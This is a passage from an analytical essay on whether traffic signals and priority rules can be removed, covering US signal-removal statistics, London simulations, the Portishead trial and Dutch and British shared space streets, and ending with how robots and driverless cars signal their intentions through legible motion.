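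Suppose the model predicts 2 crashes a year, the site had 5 in its only year of records, and *w* is 0.5. The expected number is then 3.5. If the site has 3 crashes in the year after conversion, that is a 40% fall from the recorded 5 but only a 14% fall from the empirical Bayes estimate of 3.5. A longer record gets more weight, so if the site had averaged 5 crashes a year for three years, *w* would fall to 0.25 under the same assumptions and the expected number would rise to 4.25. Three crashes would then be a 29% fall.

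Persaud and colleagues found about 24% fewer crashes than they would have expected had the signals stayed. This is the most convincing evidence that removing signals can make an intersection safer. The reduction is much smaller than the 60% fall in the raw figures for the 26 all-way stops in the federal sample. The two groups of intersections differ, but chance may well explain some of the gap.

The result for pedestrians is much weaker. The CMF Clearinghouse's *Remove unwarranted signal (one-lane, one-way streets, excluding major arterials)*, an entry in a database of crash estimates for road engineers, gives an 18% reduction in crashes involving pedestrians, with an adjusted standard error of 31 percentage points. The range within two standard errors runs from an 80% fall to a 44% rise, so we can learn almost nothing from the figure. The entry also lists the method as a simple before-and-after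 comparison, which does not correct for regression to the mean. For angle and turning crashes, the Clearinghouse gives a 24% reduction with a standard error of 14 points, which is more precise but still leaves a wide range.

The database entry describes these signals as "unwarranted", meaning that they stood on quiet streets where traffic didn't justify them. A driver at a crossing of two one-way streets also has to watch for cars from only one side. These results therefore give no reason to expect a 24% improvement from removing signals where two busy main roads meet.

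### Five London sites, hour by hour

Traffic at one junction also varies over the day, so the best form of control may vary with it. Chandra (2009) examined this in *Economic Impact of Traffic Signals*, a report by the consultants Colin Buchanan for the Greater London Authority. He simulated five sites with and without their signals, including a large roundabout and a stretch of the Edgware Road with seven junctions. Without signals, the simulated drivers gave way to traffic from the right at crossroads and the roundabout. At T-junctions, those on the smaller road gave way.

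Each entry below gives the average delay per vehicle in seconds, first with signals and then without.

| Site | Morning peak | Midday | Evening peak | Night |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Edgware Road** | 111 → 129 | 85 → 70 | 106 → 154 | 76 → 60 |
| **Target Roundabout** | 243 → 243 | 113 → 197 | 162 → 208 | 47 → 37 |
| **River Road** | 55 → 79 | 59 → 57 | 59 → 66 | 36 → 31 |
| **East Barnet** | 48 → 36 | 22 → 18 | 30 → 25 | 12 → 11 |
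| **Norwood Road** | 56 → 62 | 49 → 43 | 56 → 60 | 32 → 29 |

Removing the signals saved time at all five sites at night and at four of them at midday. In the morning and evening peaks, the signals were clearly better at three sites. This agrees with the earlier capacity arithmetic, in which stop signs matched a signal only until traffic became heavy. East Barnet, where traffic is fairly light all day, did better without signals at every hour.

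The roundabout shows that the balance of traffic matters as well as its volume. At midday, many vehicles had conflicting paths, and without signals the average delay rose by almost three quarters. A heavy stream from one entrance can leave hardly any gaps for drivers at the next, and a signal can interrupt that stream to let them in.

In the simulation of morning traffic on the Edgware Road, removing the lights caused gridlock and cut the number of vehicles that got through by 17%, from 10,851 to 8,975. The delay figures leave out the vehicles that never got through, so they understate how much the signals helped.

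Chandra also converted the results into money, counting mainly travel time, but also vehicle running costs and carbon emissions. The effect of keeping the signals ranged from a loss of about £10,000 a year at one site to a gain of more than £800,000 a year at the roundabout. The largest loss from removing signals could therefore be about eighty times the largest saving. At the roundabout, signals that switch on only when queues build up might achieve most of the gain. Many European countries also let signals flash amber at quiet times, so that drivers proceed with caution, but British law did not allow this at junctions.

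These sums leave out safety and pedestrians, either of which could easily reverse the smaller results. Removing the Norwood Road signal would save about £11,000 a year, while an average injury collision on an urban road cost about £91,000, so one extra collision every eight years would cancel the saving. Pedestrians might also need a crossing that stops the traffic, and the delay to drivers would reduce the benefit.

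The simulation also assumed that drivers would know the new rule and follow it. For evidence on safety, Chandra looked at periods when London's signals were broken. Injury collisions then occurred at a rate of about 9 a year at each site, compared with an average of 2.4 at signalled junctions in inner London. The comparison is rough because it was often unclear whether the broken light had caused the collision. It is also a poor guide to what happens when a council replaces a light properly, because drivers at a broken light had no sign telling them who should give way. Chandra recommended live trials.

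### Portishead and Bristol

One such trial had already begun in September 2009, when North Somerset Council switched off the lights at the Cabstand, a double junction in the centre of Portishead, a town near Bristol. According to the North Somerset Times' *Lights not missed*, the lights had cost £800,000 and dated only from 2004. The Weston Mercury's *Lights turned off traffic flows claim* quotes residents who, before the trial, had seen the queues disappear when the council turned the lights off for maintenance.

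The trial lasted four weeks, and the council then left the lights off for good. The Institute of Economic Affairs' *A new approach to traffic in towns* reports the best-known results, that journey times fell by more than half despite an increase in traffic and safety did not get worse. *Traffic Signal Pie*, a blog post by a highway engineer (The Ranty Highwayman, 2016), cites figures from a 2010 film about the trial that show the junction handling 2,000 vehicles an hour without lights, up from 1,700 with them, while the number of pedestrians stayed at 300 an hour.

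Martin Cassini, who made the film, campaigned against traffic lights. He had helped to prompt the trial and later co-wrote a report for the Institute, so these numbers come largely from one side of the argument. Keith Firth of Colin Buchanan monitored the trial, but TransportXtra's *Bristol conducts traffic light switch off trial* describes his firm as a champion of switching off lights. That makes the firm's favourable verdict on most of London's signals more persuasive.

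Traffic in Portishead probably improved. Residents had noticed the difference before the trial, and the North Somerset Times later reported that traffic still ran smoothly. The size of the improvement is much less certain, and there is even less evidence on safety. The Ranty Highwayman found two collisions with slight injuries in the five years before the switch-off and two in the five years after. Even if the true risk had doubled, there would have been about a one-in-four chance of two or fewer collisions after the switch-off.

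The council still set rules for drivers. During the trial it imposed a 20 mph speed limit and used signs to tell drivers to give way to pedestrians. It later added zebra crossings, where drivers must stop for people on foot, and mini-roundabouts. According to Cassini's own film, "signal switch-off is not enough on its own", because most drivers still assumed they had right of way.

That assumption matters most to people who can't easily dodge a car or see whether it is slowing down. In TransportXtra's *Pedestrians angered by traffic light switch off trial*, Firth said trials in three places had shown benefits for road users but had met "overwhelming opposition" from vulnerable pedestrians, including people with impaired sight or mobility. Traffic counts would not show this problem, especially if the people affected stopped using the junction.

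Bristol followed in 2010, after a *Bristol Evening Post* campaign called "Put that light out". Jon Rogers, the councillor responsible for transport, said that many motorists couldn't see why some junctions needed lights. He also cited commentators who thought people could learn to be as polite in cars as they are on foot. That idea relies more on drivers working things out among themselves than Portishead's give-way signs did. The TransportXtra report appeared before the council had switched off all the lights in the trial, too early to show whether drivers became as polite as hoped.

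### How many signals could go?

In *The case against traffic lights*, a film for the BBC programme *Newsnight*, Cassini argued that signals in general make roads more dangerous, congested and polluted. In 2016 he and the economist Richard Wellings developed the argument in *Seeing Red*, a report for the Institute of Economic Affairs. They wrote that the number of traffic lights in Britain grew by about 25% between 2000 and 2014, while traffic hardly grew. They estimated that a two-minute delay to every car trip costs about £16 billion a year. In their view, lights also encourage drivers to speed up to beat the red. They wanted to replace most lights with junctions where everyone gives way or drivers take turns, and suggested that Britain could remove roughly 80% of its lights.

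The American figures give some support to the point about drivers racing the lights, since rear-end crashes nearly halved after signals were removed. The other numbers are weaker. The £16 billion is the value of a hypothetical two-minute delay, and Wellings and Cassini didn't measure how much delay lights cause. The Institute of Economic Affairs also notes that 44% of injury accidents in Westminster happened at traffic lights, but the busiest junctions tend to have lights and would have many accidents anyway. The 80% comes from Portishead and two continental towns, Drachten and Bohmte, which had scrapped more than that share of their signals. Those towns are well known because people regard them as successes. In the London simulations, removing the lights for the whole day was beneficial at only two of the five sites.

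Traffic engineers had made similar complaints for years. Firth (2007), in *Don't underestimate the valuable role that traffic signals can play*, commended Cassini for raising the issue but thought a lack of factual information had substantially weakened Cassini's paper. Firth later monitored the Portishead trial, so he was evidently willing to see the idea tested.

The Ranty Highwayman, an engineer, objected that *Seeing Red* counted drivers' time and ignored everyone else's. Four times a day, the engineer usually waited about a minute for a green signal at a pedestrian crossing, and asked why nobody put a cost on that time. Without the signal, though, it would often be hard to cross at all. The engineer also warned that a few weeks with the lights off is too short a test, and that such schemes often change so much else that before and after aren't comparable, but agreed that installing the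 Portishead lights had probably been a mistake.

The two sides agree more about individual junctions than their rhetoric suggests. Cassini accepts that signals can be useful at major junctions in peak hours. The RAC Foundation, a motoring research charity, says in *Every Second Counts* that signals improve safety and help traffic flow at busy junctions but do harm in some places. They disagree mainly about how many junctions count as busy, and whether pedestrians' time and confidence matter as much as drivers' time.

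A study of Detroit gives a more careful estimate of how many signals a city could remove. The city's population has fallen by 61% since 1950, leaving it with signals meant for a much larger city. Michael Schrader and Joseph Hummer of Wayne State University studied a sample of 100 signals. *On the Benefits of Traffic Signal Removal* (Rojc, 2015) reports that they applied the results to the 1,021 signals they considered eligible and concluded that the city could remove 460, or 30% of its total. Sampling error alone makes that figure uncertain by about 100 signals either way.

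A Wayne State University study puts the savings at $460,000 to $3.7 million a year. This is the official running cost of $1,000 to $8,000 per signal multiplied by 460 signals, so it excludes drivers' time and crashes. The 30% figure is a calculation of where two-way or all-way stops could handle the traffic, not a measurement of what happened after the city installed them. Surprisingly, Schrader and Hummer found no correlation between the fall in population and the number of signals worth considering for removal. They thought this was because many drivers from outside Detroit still pass through its neighbourhoods.

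American engineers now have a standard procedure for testing the removal of a signal. Caltrans (2026), California's transport department, tells them to choose the replacement control first, clear anything blocking drivers' view and inform the public. They then put up the stop signs, set the lights to flash or cover them for at least 90 days, and remove the signal if the data support it. Clearing the view is sensible because two-way stops performed badly where drivers couldn't see. The 90 days should be enough to reveal long queues or confused drivers. But an intersection with the federal sample's average of about 2.4 crashes a year would average only 0.6 in that time, so engineers would need several years of records to tell whether the new rule was safer.

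## Shared space streets, where priority is left to the users

Shared space streets do without most of the signs that show drivers whom to give way to, such as those Portishead's council put up when it turned off its traffic lights. The idea comes from Hans Monderman, a traffic engineer who worked in the Dutch province of Friesland. *Shared Space en de fietser* (Broer, 2008) describes an early attempt on the main road through the village of Oudehaske, where Monderman removed all the road signs and replaced the asphalt with brick. He found that people then drove more slowly and had fewer accidents.

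### How uncertainty is meant to make a street safer

Monderman thought that signs and markings let drivers stop paying attention. A driver with a clear lane and the right of way has little need to look at the people on the pavement. A driver without these doesn't know who goes first, so they have to watch what other people are doing, and watching carefully will also make them slow down. At low speed, people have time to make eye contact or wave someone across, and they can use ordinary politeness to decide who goes first.

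Fryslân Province's *Shared Space Final Evaluation and Results* (2008), the closing report of a European project built on these ideas, puts the critical speed at around 30 km/h. The report links this speed to the top speed of a human runner, on the theory that people can communicate by gesture and eye contact only below that speed. Monderman didn't want to treat every road this way. Gerlach, Methorst and colleagues explain in *Sinn und Unsinn von Shared Space* that his slow streets needed a separate network of fast roads with ordinary traffic rules, because drivers tolerate low speeds only for a short distance.

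Research on ordinary roads gives some support to the idea that uncertainty makes drivers slow down. Edquist and Corben (2012), in *Potential application of Shared Space principles in urban road design*, report that drivers slow down on narrow roads and speed up when the centre and edge lines are clearer. Drivers also slow down where they can't see far ahead, but not enough to react in time if something emerges from the hidden area. Their caution may also fade with familiarity, since people who know a railway crossing well are less likely to look for trains.

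The broadest test on shared streets came from the consultants MVA, who studied ten British sites for the Department for Transport. They scored each site on features such as missing kerbs, crossings and markings, and found slower traffic at sites with higher scores. Moody and Melia point out in *Shared space* that this doesn't show which caused which. Engineers may have been more willing to remove kerbs and markings where traffic was already slow. MVA's analysis also left out narrowed or bent roadways, which slow traffic on their own and may have been more common at the high-scoring sites.

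NHL-Kenniscentrum Shared Space's *De opbrengsten van 15 jaar Shared Space* (2013) evaluated the schemes in Smallingerland, the municipality that includes Drachten. It reports that road users were more alert and anticipated each other more, and that cars slowed down, but concludes that no improvement in safety could be demonstrated. The knowledge centre that produced the report is devoted to shared space, so it had no obvious reason to play down the benefits. SWOV, the Dutch institute for road safety research, also considers the safety effect undetermined and wants a proper evaluation before shared space is widely used.

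Broer reports that Letty Aarts, a researcher at SWOV, thinks the alertness people get from feeling unsafe helps only at low speeds, because at higher speeds they react too late anyway. If she is right, designers can't rely on uncertainty to slow traffic and also need narrow lanes or a tight layout.

### Three streets in the north of the Netherlands

The best-known examples are two junctions in Drachten and a shopping street in Haren, near Groningen. None of them is free of rules.

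The Laweiplein in Drachten was a large crossing with traffic lights, used by about 18,000 motor vehicles and 5,000 cyclists a day. In 2001 the town turned it into a roundabout in the middle of a paved square with fountains. Broer found four traffic signs there, where national recommendations would have called for twenty. But drivers still had to give way at triangles painted on the road, and cyclists crossing the entrances had priority.

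De Drift, a few streets away, is closer to the theory. The town removed the traffic lights there in 1998 and laid a level brick surface with no signs. About 15,000 vehicles and 7,000 cyclists use it each day under the basic rules of Dutch traffic, mainly that traffic from the right goes first. Haren rebuilt 800 metres of its main shopping street, the Rijksstraatweg, in 2003. Users all mix only in the small squares at the street's junctions. Between the squares, trees, railings and lamp posts still separate the pavement from the road.

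All three places have zebra crossings, which residents or disability groups asked for and the designers didn't want. Haren also had to put up blue "footpath" signs so that the police could fine drivers who parked on the pavement. Without a kerb, it no longer legally counted as a pavement, and drivers caught parking there could argue that it was a parking strip.

Gerlach and colleagues give the number of recorded accidents in each year, in order.

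| Site | Before | Year of rebuilding | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Laweiplein** | 10, 9, 13, 9 (1997–2000) | 4 (2001) | 10, 3, 1, 1, 2 (2002–2006) |
| **De Drift** | 1, 8, 2, 9 (1994–1997) | 3 (1998) | 4, 0, 4, 8, 4, 8, 5, 4 (1999–2006) |
| **Haren** | 13, 16, 16, 9, 19, 7 (1997–2002) | 11 (2003) | 4, 6, 7 (2004–2006) |

The fall in accidents at the Laweiplein is too large to be due to chance, but the town also built a roundabout there. Roundabouts slow everyone down and remove the crashes caused by running a red light or turning left across oncoming traffic. Gerlach and colleagues say that a fall of this kind is not unusual when a roundabout replaces signals, and that the shared space features were not the main cause. Accidents with serious injuries were also very few, with two in the four years before the redesign and none in the five years after. Even if the risk had stayed the same,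 both would have happened in the earlier period about one time in five.

The ten accidents of 2002 don't fit Monderman's theory well, though one bad year isn't much evidence either way. Drivers should have been most uncertain, and so most careful, when the layout was new, yet that was by far the worst year after the rebuilding. They may have had to learn how the new junction worked before they could use it safely.

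De Drift tests the idea most directly, because it has no roundabout that could also have affected accidents, and the results there were disappointing. Accidents barely fell, from an average of 5.0 a year before the redesign to 4.6 after. Injury accidents, mostly involving cyclists, rose from one in the four years before to nine in the eight years after, though chance alone would produce a split at least that uneven about one time in ten.

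Haren's record is the most encouraging. The street had ten injury accidents in the six years before the work and none in the three years after it, which would happen less than 2% of the time if nothing had changed. But the total had already dropped to seven in 2002, the year before the rebuilding. Gerlach and colleagues suspect that clearing away parked cars and signs caused the improvement, because drivers and pedestrians could then see each other sooner. If so, Haren became safer because people there are *less* uncertain about what is around them.

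Edquist and Corben gathered accident records for eighteen shared space schemes, mostly Dutch or British, and found no consistent rise or fall in accidents. In the Danish town of Christiansfeld, the central junction went from about three deaths or serious injuries a year to none in three years. At a junction in Oosterwolde, in Friesland, accidents rose from eight in five years to nine in three, one of them serious. Many of the evaluations covered only short periods and had no comparison site.

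### Shorter waits and more complaints at the Laweiplein

The new Laweiplein appears to have reduced delays. Moody and Melia read the original evaluation, by the NHL university in Leeuwarden, as finding less delay for both vehicles and pedestrians. Fryslân Province reports that the average delay per vehicle fell from 53 seconds to between 26 and 35. Edquist and Corben give slightly different figures from the evaluation, 50 seconds before and 15 to 30 after, depending on where drivers entered and left. Meanwhile, traffic in the busiest hour grew by about a third, from 1,407 vehicles in 2000 to 1,854 in 2005. The English version of the text by Gerlach and colleagues reports that the time lost by all road users increased, but this is almost certainly a translation error, since the German text reports a decrease.

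Even so, the share of people who described the traffic flow as poor rose from 5% to 66%, an increase the evaluation called "dramatic". A driver at a red light can simply wait for green, while one approaching a busy roundabout has to keep looking for a gap among cars and bicycles. People may experience that effort as bad traffic even when they get through sooner.

More respondents also called the place unsafe after the rebuilding (45%, up from 30%), even though recorded accidents were falling. Among older people the share rose from 38% to 47%. Most of the increase came from drivers and cyclists, and pedestrians' answers didn't change. That fits Monderman's theory fairly well, since he wanted to unsettle drivers. But only about one respondent in ten was on foot, so the survey is weak evidence of how pedestrians felt.

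### An old priority that outlived its signs

De Drift handles about 1,500 vehicles an hour, although the German engineering handbook allows only 600 to 800 for a crossing where traffic from the right goes first.

The explanation seems to be that drivers don't follow the rule. Gerlach and colleagues observed that drivers on the through road act as if it still had priority, and that drivers on the side roads yield to them. German researchers who measured more than 1,300 vehicles an hour at similar junctions saw the same behaviour. This behaviour saves time for the same reason that batching does.

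This is a convention in Lewis's sense, based on precedent. Nobody announced it, and it contradicts the only written rule about priority at the junction. It works badly for cyclists, many of whom cross the main flow of cars. A cyclist coming from the right legally has priority, but a driver on the through road may not expect to stop. Gerlach and colleagues think this makes gaps hard for cyclists to judge and causes frequent conflicts.

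Broer saw some cyclists hesitate for minutes. Others rode to the zebra crossing and crossed there, and a few rode straight into the road, assuming cars would stop. Otto van Boggelen, coordinator of the Dutch cycling council, thought that the "right of the strongest" prevailed there. He expected his eighty-year-old mother to manage a roundabout where cyclists have priority, but to find De Drift difficult. Even Koop Kerkstra, the municipality's head of traffic, said it was about the maximum that people could handle without regulation.

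### Elwick Square

In 2008 Ashford, a town in Kent, opened Elwick Square, a shared space on a former one-way ring road that had traffic lights, guardrails and kerbs. The square has a level granite surface and a 20 mph limit, and carries about 11,000 vehicles a day. Each road entrance has a "courtesy crossing", which looks like a suitable place to cross but gives pedestrians no legal priority. The scheme won national awards, and MVA ranked it second of its ten sites for how thoroughly it applied the shared space idea.

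Moody and Melia filmed the square in 2011 and mapped people's paths. Of the 281 movements, 179 involved crossing the traffic area, and 56% of those went round the edge instead of through the middle. Pedestrians gave way first in 72% of conflicts with vehicles. In some of these, the driver then stopped too and let the pedestrian go, but in 52% of all conflicts the pedestrian waited at the side until the traffic had passed. At the courtesy crossings, where pedestrians behaved as if on a zebra crossing, drivers gave way first in only 37% of conflicts. People ran 17% of the times they crossed.

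MVA had reported that every pedestrian in the square followed their "desire line", the route they would naturally take. It had watched only 30 people and drew the desire lines after seeing where people walked. Someone who detoured to avoid traffic could therefore be counted as following their desire line. Moody and Melia marked out their zones before filming, which makes their result more convincing.

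In interviews with 144 people in the square, 80% of those who remembered the old layout said they had felt safer in it. Sharing the space worried 91% of women and 58% of men. Nearly all the women and most of the men thought they had less priority than vehicles. Changes were wanted by 83% of daily users, compared with 56% of those who came less than once a week, which suggests that the unease did not come from unfamiliarity. People most often asked for formal crossings.

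One square on a former ring road, with heavy traffic and nothing to shelter behind, is a difficult test of shared space. But MVA also found that pedestrians gave way more often than drivers at most of the ten sites. Drivers gave way less often where there were more vehicles and more often where there were more pedestrians.

### Priority between unequal parties

The two drivers in the crossing game had the same amount to lose. Suppose instead that a driver would lose 100 seconds in a crash and a pedestrian would lose 10,000. By the earlier calculation, the driver can go if about 90% sure that the pedestrian will wait, while the pedestrian has to be 99.9% sure that the driver will. A real driver risks far more than 100 seconds, including the horror of hurting someone and perhaps a criminal trial, but the pedestrian still has more to lose.

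A convention that drivers go first is therefore the easier one to start. It is also easy to maintain, since every pedestrian who waits gives the next driver another reason to expect pedestrians to wait. Nobody has to be rude for this to happen, because a polite driver who slows slightly may still see the pedestrian stop and reasonably drive on.

Hammond and Musselwhite note in *The attitudes, perceptions and concerns of pedestrians and vulnerable road users* that the theory behind shared space assumes people adjust their behaviour to keep their own risk at a comfortable level. The theory tends to overlook that drivers often underestimate the risk they impose on others, so a driver can feel comfortable at a speed that frightens people outside the car.

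Pedestrians can gain priority when there are many of them and few cars. When many people are crossing, a driver has good reason to expect that someone will step out, and once one person does, others can follow. When there are many cars, a pedestrian who gets one driver to stop may still have to persuade the next. This probably explains MVA's findings on traffic and pedestrian flow. Cars have legal priority on the street that crosses the market square in Bocholt, Germany, but according to Gerlach and colleagues, pedestrians tend to take priority there. Fewer than 1,000 cars use the street each day, and they meet the main stream of shoppers.

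In Bicchieri's terms, getting a driver to stop for someone weaker requires a norm more than a convention, because the driver would usually lose nothing by going on. Pedestrians can usually sanction a driver who doesn't stop only by glaring as the car leaves. Monderman accepted that road design wouldn't change what he called "the 15 percent of drivers who will behave badly". At Elwick Square's busiest times, with around 860 vehicles an hour, 15% would mean a badly behaved driver about every 28 seconds.

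A marked zebra crossing deals with the problem through an explicit rule that favours the weaker party. It gives pedestrians more reason to expect drivers to stop, and lets the police punish drivers who don't. That may be why people in Drachten, Haren and Ashford all asked for formal crossings.

### People who can't make eye contact

Blind people can't negotiate by eye contact. Many also use the kerb to tell where the pavement ends, and a level surface has no kerb. Edquist and Corben add that deaf people may not hear a bicycle coming from behind, that older people may be too slow to get out of the way, and that children and people with cognitive impairments may find it hard to work out when to cross.

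In MVA's interviews, people with impaired sight preferred raised kerbs, while people with other disabilities preferred a flat surface. The samples were very small, but observations in the Netherlands are consistent with this. Gerlach and colleagues saw an unusually large number of wheelchair users in Drachten and Haren, none in obvious difficulty. Yet when 46 transport specialists toured the sites, 23 found serious defects in Haren for people with impaired walking or sight. By then, De Drift had guidance strips for blind pedestrians, but they covered only the junction and didn't connect to a usable route.

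Hammond and Musselwhite studied a street that should have been much easier to use than Elwick Square. Widemarsh Street in Hereford had between 14,000 and 21,000 pedestrians a day, most vehicles were banned from mid-morning until 4:30 pm, and the designers had kept a low kerb, 4 to 5 cm high, in a contrasting colour. The researchers walked the street with thirteen people who were elderly or had impaired mobility or sight, during the hours when cars could use it. They then held group discussions and collected questionnaires from 100 passers-by. People liked the street very much, especially its appearance, but were concerned about the kerbs and about letting vehicles in.

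Accident counts can miss these problems. If the people most at risk stop coming, accidents may fall while the street becomes less useful to them. Some people interviewed in Ashford said they had avoided the square for a time or knew others who did, and one parent wouldn't let a child cross it alone. Street interviews also understate avoidance, because they reach only people who still come.

The best-known British survey has the opposite bias, because people chose whether to take part and those with a bad experience had more reason to do so. *Accidents by Design* (2015), by Lord Holmes, a blind member of the House of Lords and former Paralympic swimmer, reported that 63% of respondents rated their experience of shared space as poor and 35% actively avoided it. The 35% figure can't be generalized to the whole population, or even to all disabled people, but it does show that avoidance goes well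 beyond a few anecdotes from Ashford.

### Policy, and the defenders' replies

British policy extended shared space to busier streets before there was much evidence about them. According to Moody and Melia, the official *Manual for Streets* of 2007 recommended shared space only where traffic was light, and its 2010 sequel dropped that condition. The government then presented its 2011 guidance as evidence-based. The guidance put casualties on shared space streets at about the same level as on conventional streets, although an earlier stage of the same research had found two Dutch studies suggesting more risk at higher traffic volumes.

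The government reversed course in July 2018, when its *Inclusive Transport Strategy* withdrew the 2011 guidance and asked councils to pause level-surface schemes still at the planning stage in places with a lot of traffic and pedestrians, such as high streets. The request didn't cover quiet residential streets. Earlier that year the Chartered Institution of Highways and Transportation, a professional body, had recommended dropping the term "shared space" because it covered such different designs.

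Written German guidance was already more restrictive. Gerlach and colleagues cite limits of 400 vehicles an hour and 30 km/h for streets where everyone mixes on one surface. De Drift carries nearly four times that many vehicles an hour.

Supporters of shared space have several answers to its critics. Cyclists complained that Haren was using them to slow down cars. Wim Eggens, the town's traffic adviser, told Broer that the design gave cyclists back some power, and that it didn't matter if they slowed the traffic because drivers were guests there. Van Boggelen, who was very critical of De Drift, agreed with Eggens about Haren, where a cyclist can swerve onto the level pavement if a lorry blocks the road. Henk Veenstra, a provincial official, defended De Drift by walking backwards across it. He said that you needed some nerve, but that drivers wouldn't kill you.

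Another reply is that discomfort is part of the design, because people who feel unsafe take more care. The surveys at the Laweiplein are compatible with this, but it is too convenient as a general defence, because it turns every complaint into evidence of success and doesn't account for people who stay away. Rob Methorst, a safety specialist at the Dutch transport ministry and one of Gerlach's co-authors, called it outright nonsense. The Smallingerland evaluation accepted that unease could lead to avoidance and recommended more public information, including people on the street to guide anxious users.

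Planners had answered each problem with more signs, police, testing and fines, and De Haan (2020), a traffic psychologist at the same knowledge centre, asked where this would end. Cluttered streets do have many unnecessary signs. Gerlach and colleagues report that the German town of Selm reviewed 1,100 of its traffic signs in 1998 and removed the 471 it judged superfluous. But a town can remove superfluous signs without making anyone negotiate for priority.

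The most useful defence of shared space is that it suits some places better than others. In Smallingerland, residents' groups in the villages supported the idea and tended to deal with problems themselves, for instance by confronting drivers through the next village's website. Neighbourhood councils in the town were more likely to press for signs, rules and separate space for cyclists. Villagers probably know the drivers and will meet them again, so disapproval can work as a sanction.

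The Dutch organisation of blind and partially sighted people takes a similar view. According to the European Blind Union's *OVN, our Dutch member, presents their own position on Shared Spaces*, the organisation wants shared space only where a sense of community can be expected, often in small projects whose users feel like co-owners. It considers regional shopping areas, major transport hubs and main traffic routes unsuitable.

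## How agents signal and read each other's intentions

Before people can settle among themselves who goes first, they each have to guess what the others are about to do. Monderman expected them to do this through eye contact and gesture. A driverless car can't make eye contact and a computer program has no body, so such agents need other ways to show what they intend.

### Legible and predictable movement

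Legibility is how quickly and confidently an observer can infer an agent's intention from its actions. *Legibility and Predictability of Robot Motion* (Dragan, Lee and Srinivasa, 2013) distinguishes it from predictability, which is how well a movement matches what an observer who already knows the goal would expect. *Integrating human observer inferences into robot motion planning* (Dragan and Srinivasa, 2014) illustrates the difference with handwriting. Friends who opened your diary would expect your everyday scrawl, which is predictable but hard to read.

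Their model assumes that observers expect efficient movement. Each path has a cost, such as its length, and the observer considers costlier paths exponentially less likely. If a robot has moved from its start *S* to a point *Q*, the observer's probability for a goal *G* is proportional to

P(*G*) × exp(−[cost so far + lowest cost from *Q* to *G* − lowest cost from *S* to *G*]).

P(*G*) is the probability before the robot moves. The bracket is the extra distance the robot would have to cover if it were really heading for *G*, so a goal loses probability when the path so far looks like a detour on the way to it. The legibility of a whole path is the average probability that the observer gives to the true goal *G*\*, with early moments weighted more:

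legibility = ∫ P(*G*\* | path up to time *t*) *f*(*t*) d*t* / ∫ *f*(*t*) d*t*

A simple choice for the weight *f*(*t*) is the time remaining, *T* − *t*, where *T* is the duration of the whole movement.

Suppose a delivery robot crosses a lobby towards two doors 10 m ahead, one 2 m to the left of its starting point and the other 2 m to the right. Its destination is the right-hand door. It can head straight there, or it can move diagonally during the first 2.5 m until it is directly opposite the door and then go straight ahead. Paths are judged by their length in metres, with shorter paths being better. The observer starts with no idea which door the robot is heading for.

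| Distance forward | Observer's probability for the right door, direct path | The same, early swerve |
|---|---|---|
| 0 m | 50% | 50% |
| 2.5 m | 56% | 73% |
| 5 m | 68% | 80% |
| 7.5 m | 85% | 90% |
| 10 m | 98% | 98% |

If the robot advances steadily and we give these five moments weights of 4, 3, 2, 1 and 0, the direct path scores 0.59 and the swerve 0.67. Someone who wants to be 70% sure before choosing the other door can decide when the robot has come 2.2 m forward on the swerve, compared with 5.4 m on the direct path. The swerve is only half a metre longer, but its predictability on Dragan and Srinivasa's scale is 60% of the direct path's.

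In some layouts the formula gives higher scores to ever wider swerves, but Dragan and Srinivasa (2013), in *Generating Legible Motion*, found that beyond a certain limit, exaggerated movement confused people and made them less confident about the robot's goal. They may decide that the robot is broken or going somewhere else. The remedy is to cap the cost of the path. Exaggeration also fails if the robot is heading for a third door between the other two, because a swerve to either side suggests the wrong door.

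Dragan and Srinivasa compared legible and direct paths in a study of 432 people recruited online, using videos of a moving dot, a two-armed robot called HERB and a human arm. In the legibility test, viewers stopped the video as soon as they knew which of two objects the dot or hand was heading for. On a score that rewarded early correct answers, the legible paths averaged 6.75 and the direct ones 5.73, while random guessing would have scored about 2.5. The effect was real but small, as the choice of path explained about 2% of the variation.

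The predictability test failed for HERB, whose direct reach was no closer to what people expected than its curved one. When the researchers asked five more people how HERB would reach for the object, each imagined a different motion. One thought it would move a single joint at a time, and another that it would push against the second object for support. An agent can signal by departing from normal movement only if observers agree on what is normal. They can agree more easily about cars than about unfamiliar robots, because most people have watched cars all their lives.

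### Braking, creeping and position

A driver who brakes early does much the same as the swerving robot. A car travelling at 30 km/h needs about 12 m to stop if it brakes at 3 metres per second squared. If the driver waits until the last 12 m to brake, the car moves exactly like one that isn't going to stop until it reaches that point. Braking more gently from 25 m away gives a pedestrian the first sign 1.6 seconds sooner, though gentle braking is also harder to notice. The car takes 1.6 seconds longer to reach the line, but the driver may get that time back if the pedestrian crosses early and the car never has to stop.

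A driver who creeps forward at a junction shows that they want to go and tests whether others will let them. Position also signals intention, since a car near the edge of its lane may be about to leave it. Tran, Dey and Tomitsch (2026), in *Rethinking External Communication of Autonomous Vehicles*, describe such movements as pedestrians' main source of information about cars. They add that this seems largely true of driverless cars too, based on trials in which researchers hid the driver inside the seat.

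Wang, Worrall and Hespanhol (2024), in *Pedestrian-Vehicle Interaction in Shared Space*, studied how people respond in places without traffic rules. They analysed video from a small electric car, similar to a golf cart, that a person drove around a Sydney university campus over 14 months. The 52 drives included about 5.6 hours in two pedestrian areas and a car park.

The researchers counted 304 reactions to the car. Pedestrians changed their path in 36% of them, people standing in the way moved aside in another 13%, and people stopped to let the car pass in 7%. People smiled in 9% of cases but waved the car on in only a handful.

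These figures leave out anyone who walked on without reacting. The operator also avoided the horn and direct communication with pedestrians, so people had few gestures to answer. But the car was travelling at less than 8 km/h, slow enough for the kind of negotiation Monderman had in mind, and people still responded to it mostly by moving.

People can't read a signal given by movement if they aren't looking. In 29 cases the pedestrians were on their phones, and most of them changed course abruptly when they noticed the car. In 25 cases a pedestrian warned a companion about the car. Once, a passer-by told a wheelchair user and two helpers that the car was waiting, after they had unknowingly blocked a narrow entrance for two and a half minutes.

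### Telling and asking in a lane change

A driver who edges towards the next lane shows an intention and also learns something from the response. Li, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Pride and Prejudice*, model both sides of this exchange in terms of information gain, a measure of how far new evidence shifts a belief:

information gain = Σ P(after) × log₂[P(after) / P(before)]

Suppose Ann wants to move in front of Bob and thinks he is equally likely to be accommodating or stubborn. Bob slows down, and Ann is now 90% sure that he is accommodating. She has gained 0.53 bits of information, where one bit is what you learn from the result of a fair coin toss.

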